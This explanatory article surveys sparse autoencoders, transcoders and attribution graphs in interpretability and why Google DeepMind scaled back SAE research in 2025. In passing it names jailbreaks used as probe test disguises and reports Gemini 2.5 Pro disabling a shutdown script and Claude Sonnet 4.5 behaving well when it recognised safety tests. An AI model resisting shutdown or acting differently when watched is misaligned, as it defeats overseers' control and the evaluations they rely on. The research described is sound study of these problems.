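# Interpretability groups that kept investing in dictionary learning after the 2025 cutback, and what became of their aims

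## What is dictionary learning, and what had been invested in it by early 2025?

Dictionary learning is a way of breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can name. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Dictionary learning finds a large set of directions such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction, together with its strength on a given input, is called a feature, and the whole set is the dictionary. Ideally, a feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a landmark or a type of programming error.

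Dictionary learning is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs. Between 2023 and January 2025, the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire all trained large dictionaries using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on practical tasks and cut back its fundamental research on SAEs. Anthropic, Goodfire and several academic groups continued working on them.

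### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Most neurons are a poor choice of unit for studying a network because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and reports finding one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, have the same problem (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

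The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, any feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. This does little harm if features are sparse, with each active on few inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings.

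Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

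The evidence for superposition is less direct in large language models, where Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they can also arise when perpendicular features, which do not overlap, are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires for one of the four cases, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two unrelated cases, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69,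 so training favours the mixed neuron. The finding that neurons are the wrong unit is therefore better supported than the idea that a definite list of features underlies them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions, then finding those directions is a problem that neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers studied in the 1990s under the name of sparse coding, often using natural images. Their methods typically search for the best combination of directions separately for every data point, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. An SAE replaces the search with a small network that estimates the combination in one step. Bricken and colleagues also preferred SAEs because an exhaustive search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is less likely to do this because it has roughly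 the computing power of one of the model's own layers.

The first half of an SAE is the encoder. It takes an activation x and computes one score for each of M features, where M is much larger than the number of dimensions:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f is the sparse code, a long list of feature strengths of which nearly all are zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

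x̂ = Df + c

The columns of D are the feature directions, and c is another offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, called L1 because it adds up the strengths, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy any activation by switching on many features at once, and those features would have little reason to mean anything. Researchers also have to fix the length of each direction, or weight the penalty by it. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions.

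Two measures recur in all later work. L0 is the number of features active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. The fraction of variance explained is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, a lower L0 typically means a worse reconstruction.

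An invented example with three dimensions and six features shows the steps. The features form three pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. The activation is x = (3.0, 0.2, −2.0). The encoder scores each feature by how far x extends in that feature's direction, then subtracts an offset of 0.5 from every score before applying the ReLU. The last column of the table uses a threshold instead, which is discussed below.

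| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength: subtract 0.5, then ReLU | Strength: threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With the ReLU, two features are active, so L0 is 2. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, −1) = (2.5, 0, −1.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.54. If the average activation is zero, guessing the average would give an error of 13.04, so the two features explain about 96% of the variance.

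Both strengths are 0.5 too low because of the L1 penalty. With λ = 1, the loss of this code is 0.54 + 4 = 4.54. The more accurate code, with strengths 3.0 and 2.0, has an error of only 0.04 but a penalty of 5, so its loss is 5.04. Training under L1 thus pushes every strength towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. A penalty on L0 itself would be 2 for both codes, so the accurate one would have the lower loss. But L0 is a count, which does not change when a weight moves by a tiny amount, so ordinary gradient training gets no signal from it.

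Two variants from 2024 avoid this problem. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose L0 directly and need no penalty. JumpReLU, the subject of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper at Google DeepMind, gives each feature a learned threshold and passes any score above it through unchanged. Its training penalises L0 directly, using an estimated gradient. In the example, TopK with K = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both return 3.0 and 2.0, which raises the variance explained to 99.7%.

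An SAE's features come without labels. Researchers, or increasingly other language models, read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose a description, which may be wrong or too broad.

### From one layer to GPT-4

Anthropic's first large result, in October 2023, came from a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons, far smaller than any model in commercial use. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion of its activations, closely studied one with 4,096 features, and argued that its typical feature was interpretable. Another team had independently developed the same technique and published it a few weeks earlier, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Nobody yet knew whether the technique would work on a large model.

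Anthropic made that question a major priority and had an answer eight months later. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others were active on security flaws in code, on flattery and on deception. When the team raised or lowered a feature's strength, the model's output often changed in the way the feature's description suggested.

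The dictionaries were also imperfect. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with a dictionary for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a loss term that revives dead features, and only 7% of their features ended up dead. In a more demanding test, they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that from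 setting the activations to zero. That measure is less informative because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it.

According to a Google DeepMind progress update, the interpretability team's two main goals had been to scale SAEs to larger models and to do basic science on them. In August 2024 the team released a collection of SAEs for outside researchers, who could rarely train their own. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers every layer and sublayer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, and selected layers of a third. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions at different levels of sparsity. The project used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. But the team wrote that the field had no consensus on how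 to measure the quality of an SAE.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, released dictionaries for two of Meta's open Llama models on 10 January 2025, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The dictionary for the 70B model has an L0 of 121, and the one for the 8B model has an L0 of 91.

| Release | Model | Where in the model | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
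| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer transformer | Its 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | All layers of the two smaller models, three of the largest | About 16,000 to 1 million each, over 30 million in total |
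| Goodfire, January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Layers 19 and 50 | Not given in the announcement |

### What the builders hoped to get

One hope was that dictionary learning would produce a complete list of a model's concepts. Bricken and colleagues observed that the space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with its size, so nobody can search or enumerate it unless it splits into independent parts. With a full dictionary, an investigator could in principle go through the entries and check for anything dangerous, an idea called enumerative safety. This hope explains why groups raced to build larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be to give that concept its own feature. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take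 billions or trillions of features. It added that a list of features at one point in a model doesn't explain how the model computes them, a problem that transcoders and attribution graphs later addressed.

The other hope was that dictionary learning would produce a useful tool. OpenAI wanted features for monitoring and steering its models in the short term, and strong assurances about their behaviour only later. Lieberum and colleagues listed possible uses such as detecting and fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents. Such a tool does not need a complete dictionary, because one reliable feature for deception would be worth having even if millions of others were missing. A long and accurate list of concepts could also be little help with any particular task.

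Simpler techniques already existed for many of these jobs, and dictionary learning is later compared with them. One is the linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations. To detect harmful requests, for instance, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless requests and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for the harmful ones. Training a probe requires labelled examples and a concept chosen in advance. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it.

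Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding, strengthening or suppressing a direction in its activations while it runs. The direction can be an SAE feature or the difference between the average activation on texts with some property and the average on texts without it. Goodfire tested steering with its features on targets such as "talk like a pirate", and had another language model score the responses from 0 to 10.

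Probes and subtracted directions don't require a dictionary, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that SAEs, by contrast, are expensive and difficult to train. But with an SAE, researchers don't have to name the concept first. Sharkey and colleagues likewise distinguish probes, which researchers use to find the part of a network that matches a given concept, from dictionary learning, which finds the parts and leaves researchers to work out what they do.

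## Why did Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders in 2025?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back on SAEs because they repeatedly did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, in the team's own experiment and in several others. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the decision in March 2025, in a collection of informal research notes. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. But better reconstruction did not show that the features were worth having, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with.

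The team therefore compared SAEs with a well-made baseline on a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with problems as hard as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something new.

### The harmful-intent experiment

The task was to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, even if the user has added a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training). The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can draw on every direction in an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features has fewer chances to do so.

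The team trained its probes on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. The out-of-distribution set had another 3,850 examples from different sources, including harmless prompts that models often refuse because they look toxic.

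To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and placed harmful-looking text inside innocuous requests, such as one to count the words. The out-of-distribution set used disguises that were not in the probes' training data.

| Disguise | In the training data | Only in the out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak added to a harmful prompt | "AIM", "cocky genius", a role play set in a television show, and an adversarial string of characters | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
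| Innocuous request about harmful-looking text | Count the words, or ignore this item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |

A prompt kept its "harmful" label even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied, so a probe that only predicted refusals would have misclassified such prompts.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution, where it misordered roughly one in a thousand harmful-harmless pairs.

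The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. A probe on the single best feature could not fit the training set. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, and a probe on about 20 fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The SAEs may have trailed the linear probe because their training data included too little conversation. For the original Gemma Scope release, the team had trained its chat-model SAEs on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed about half of the gap, and training new SAEs on chat data alone worked about equally well.

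The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe can use all of the features at once, so if it does worse, the SAE must have lost or distorted information the probe uses. On familiar kinds of prompts, performance fell by only about 0.002. Out of distribution, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. Part of the problem therefore lay in the SAEs themselves, and letting the probe use more features would not have fixed it.

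Smith and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the rest. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe. It might be a simple combination whose parts the SAEs had learned badly or missed. Or accidental patterns in the data might have features as clean as those of meaningful patterns. Better training could fix bad or missing features, but an SAE that works as intended and still does not isolate harmful intent would be a poor tool for safety work. The team guessed that several of these causes contributed but could not separate them.

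SAEs did help the team find spurious differences between its two datasets. In an early version of the project, one of the features that best separated them responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while all of the harmful examples were instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate what SAEs contributed.

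### Results from other projects

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were not enough to justify a change of direction. They also cited negative results on other kinds of probing, on steering and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).

The broadest evidence on probing came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had good standard methods. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard methods scored best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected for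 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, with one class making up 5% of the data, or with up to half of the labels flipped at random. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also often generalised worse than a standard linear probe on eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in a different language. These results agree with the harmful-intent experiment, but the two studies are not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, worked on both.

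For steering, the team cited *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford benchmark that tested methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each, with 500 concepts per task. The concepts came from the text descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, the methods that need training data received 144 examples written by another language model, half of them without the concept.

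A language model then gave every steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A response that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignored the user's question would therefore score zero.

In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse at both steering and detecting concepts than the difference between average activations with and without the concept, and Wu and colleagues called them "not competitive". The result depends partly on how well the feature descriptions match what the features do. Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning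 that needs less compute, by choosing and labelling features with a supervised procedure.

In the unlearning study, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a model's knowledge about biological weapons by holding related SAE features at fixed values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this was less effective than the baselines. The set-up later became one of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs.

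Some evidence favored SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAE features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the probe used each feature's highest value across the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues tried the same approach for detecting harmful intent and gained little. They suspected that the model already gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message, so reading the other tokens adds little. Another group beat the baselines when it used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues considered this a narrow case because a regular expression is an easy concept for an SAE to capture.

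### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders and crosscoders, are "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be". They suspected that the field had invested too much in these methods. None of the probing, steering and unlearning experiments had tested transcoders or crosscoders, so the conclusion about those two was a prediction based on their similarity to SAEs.

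The team still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging, where researchers don't yet know what is causing a model's strange behaviour, as the question-mark feature had shown on a small scale. It did not call SAEs useless or advise everyone to stop working on them, and it said it might return to them if it found an important and tractable problem or if others fixed some of the main flaws. In the meantime, it planned to study what changes inside a model during further training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

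The team recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the defects that make SAEs unhelpful in practice. One is feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. The team was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones and suffer less from absorption.

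### Does probing test whether a dictionary is good?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent experiment had not tested the claims that people make for SAEs. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not expect a probe on a few of those features to generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe.

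Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown many defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. He would have been satisfied with an SAE probe that performed nearly as well as the linear probe. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were bad or because harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model.

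Marks's point is good, and Smith and colleagues had partly conceded it in their notes, writing that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But it does not explain the loss of information in the reconstructions, since the probe trained on them could use every feature. It also matters little to someone who only wants to detect harmful prompts, because the linear probe does that better and with less compute.

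Marks suggested that a fairer experiment would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on what the features mean. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this, with language models making the choices. On three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly, one model described the eight most useful features and another ranked them by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe needed all eight. Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the two gains suggest that some of the SAE probes' poor performance came from irrelevant features that a person could have excluded by reading their descriptions.

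### Pragmatic interpretability

Over the rest of 2025, the team extended its doubts about SAEs to how it chose research in general. In a July interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". At the start of December, the team set out its general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, though it accepted that some researchers should keep trying.

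Under the new approach, a project needs what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would help the development of advanced AI go well. It also needs a proxy task, an experiment on current models that measures progress toward that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, for example, the proxy task might be to train a secret aim into a model and see whether researchers who don't know it can discover it. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and complicated ones only when those fail.

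The team's study of shutdown resistance shows how little interpretability this can involve. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and did not need to look at its activations. The reasoning suggested that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

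SAEs were the team's main example of how research goes wrong without a proxy task. The team wrote that in the six months after Anthropic's first large SAE result, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, because it could not say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant. In a talk on the same ideas, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the team had learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected, but performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

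His main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised safety tests and behaved well in them. Researchers there reduced this effect by subtracting a vector computed from a single pair of prompts, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although in 2024 the team would have expected SAEs to make such steering easier.

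In a footnote, the team wrote that the same lessons probably apply to transcoders and crosscoders, in which it had found similar strengths and weaknesses. By then, however, it counted among the successes of dictionary learning the discovery, made with cross-layer transcoders, that a model plans ahead. It also advised researchers who already have trained transcoders to treat attribution graphs as a standard tool. Much of its objection was thus to the resources needed to develop and train dictionaries, which matter less to someone who can download them.

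### Gemma Scope 2

Three weeks later, on 22 December 2025, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger set of dictionaries than its first, for outside researchers to use. It covers the pretrained and chat versions of Google's open Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The sublayers in the table are the parts of each layer that process each token separately, after attention has moved information between tokens.

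| Type of dictionary | What it reconstructs | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one of three places in a layer | All five | All |
| Transcoder | A sublayer's output, from its input | All five | All |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers together | All five | Four per model |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The outputs of many sublayers, from their inputs | 270M and 1B | All |

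McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that cross-layer transcoders require a lot of computing resources because their features write to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. To save time, they initialized each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones they had already trained. Cross-layer transcoders did give simpler attribution graphs than ordinary transcoders, with fewer features accounting for a given share of the influence on the output.

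The release also used two findings from the March notes. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the chat dictionaries on the Gemma models' responses to real user prompts, a step missing from the first release. They also penalised features that are active too often. An ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active features, so it treats two features that are each active on 10% of tokens the same as one active on 19% and another active on 1%. Very frequent features are often hard to interpret, and the extra penalty removed every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

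Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the team as saying that it stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters in total. So Google DeepMind kept investing in dictionaries despite the cutback. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental SAE research remained a low priority, but hoped that the release would be useful to others.

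McDougall and colleagues presented their work as a response to a surge of research using SAEs to study how models behave. They were more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange behaviour than in new SAE designs. Their list of open problems includes finding more downstream tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

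## How did Anthropic move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders and attribution graphs?

Anthropic began moving beyond SAEs at least five months before Google DeepMind cut back on them, and for a different reason. Anthropic's researchers wanted to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model turns a prompt into an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call SAEs "suboptimal" for this because they break up a model's representations but don't explain its computations.

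The difficulty comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. An MLP is nonlinear, so a feature's effect on the output depends on which other features are active. If SAE features for "Dallas" and "capital" go into an MLP and a feature for "Austin" comes out, researchers can't read off how much each input contributed. They have to estimate it, for example by removing one feature at a time and rerunning the model.

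A transcoder gets around this by learning to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a fixed number, which measures how far the direction the earlier feature writes overlaps with the direction the later one reads. Ameisen and colleagues credit two other groups, Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues, with tracing circuits through transcoders before them. Anthropic's contribution was to let one feature span many layers.

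### Crosscoders

A feature that a model computes early often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and SAEs trained separately on each layer learn it again each time. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that combines two features into a third over two layers. Separate SAEs would list 13 features where three would be enough, and most of the causal links between them would only connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

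Their solution, published in October 2024, was the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several layers at once. It computes one list of feature strengths from all of the layers together, then uses that list to reconstruct each layer's activation x₁, x₂, and so on:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ f + c_ℓ

Each feature has one strength but a separate direction for every layer. The sparsity penalty multiplies the strength by the summed lengths of these directions.

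Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computing power as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Many features also changed direction from layer to layer, even where they remained strong, so searching for one fixed direction would have missed part of them.

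Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models at once to find which features the models share, a use called model diffing. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things, which made the features of most interest in a comparison among the hardest to interpret.

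The important variants for tracing circuits were those whose features read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones, following the model's order of computation. The October note reports early experiments with one such design, called "cross-layer transcoders", and warns that the approach's causal description probably differs from what happens in the model.

### The cross-layer transcoder

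Ameisen and colleagues published the full method in March 2025, the month of Google DeepMind's announcement. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The strengths of the features at layer ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and E_ℓ holds the encoder weights. The prediction of the layer's MLP output adds up what the features at that layer and every earlier layer write to it:

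ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

Here y_ℓ is the real MLP output, and d_ℓ,i is one long vector made by joining all the directions that a feature writes. The constant λ sets how much sparsity counts, and c sets how quickly the penalty rises. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so its value stays near 1 for any strongly active feature. The penalty therefore shrinks strong features less than L1 does.

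The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take over 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. But they found that CLTs matched or outperformed single-layer transcoders given the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance.

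### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features combined to produce one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues start from a replacement model, a copy of the original model in which the CLT's predictions replace the MLP outputs. The copy is only a rough substitute. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, and with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them.

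For each prompt, the team then corrects the copy so that it matches the original exactly. At every layer and token, the team adds an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. An error node can influence later features, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it. The team also freezes the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the denominators used to normalise activations. Both keep the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

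With these parts frozen, every connection between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength and w(s→t) is the virtual weight. To compute the virtual weight, the team takes each direction that s writes before the target's layer, carries it forward through the frozen attention and the residual stream, and measures its overlap with the direction that t reads. All the edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold.

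For example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The numbers in the table are invented, and each name stands for a group of similar features.

| Source | Strength | Virtual weight | Target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 4.0 | 0.5 | Texas | 2.0 |
| Error node | – | – | Texas | 0.5 |
| Capital | 3.0 | 0.6 | Say a capital | 1.8 |
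| Error node | – | – | Say a capital | 0.2 |
| Texas | 2.5 | 0.8 | Say Austin | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 2.0 | 0.6 | Say Austin | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 4.0 | 0.1 | Say Austin | 0.4 |
| Error node | – | – | Say Austin | 0.4 |

The edges into "Texas" add up to 2.5. If that is above the threshold, "Texas" also acts on later features with a strength of 2.5. "Say Austin" receives 4.0 in total, half of it from "Texas". The direct edge from "Dallas" bypasses "Texas".

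To measure influence over several steps, the team divides the size of each edge by the total entering its target, multiplies these shares along each path, and adds the results. "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 50% of the input to "Say Austin", so this path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The shortcut adds 0.1, bringing the total for "Dallas" to 0.5. "Capital" contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the error nodes contribute the remaining 0.23. The graph traces 77% of the influence back to words in the prompt, a share that Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. For a whole graph, they put the shares in a matrix A and compute all paths at once as A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

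Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the team prunes them. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. After pruning, one graph for an acronym prompt still had 55 nodes. Researchers then group related features by hand. For instance, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but if the model is writing an acronym, only the word's first letter matters.

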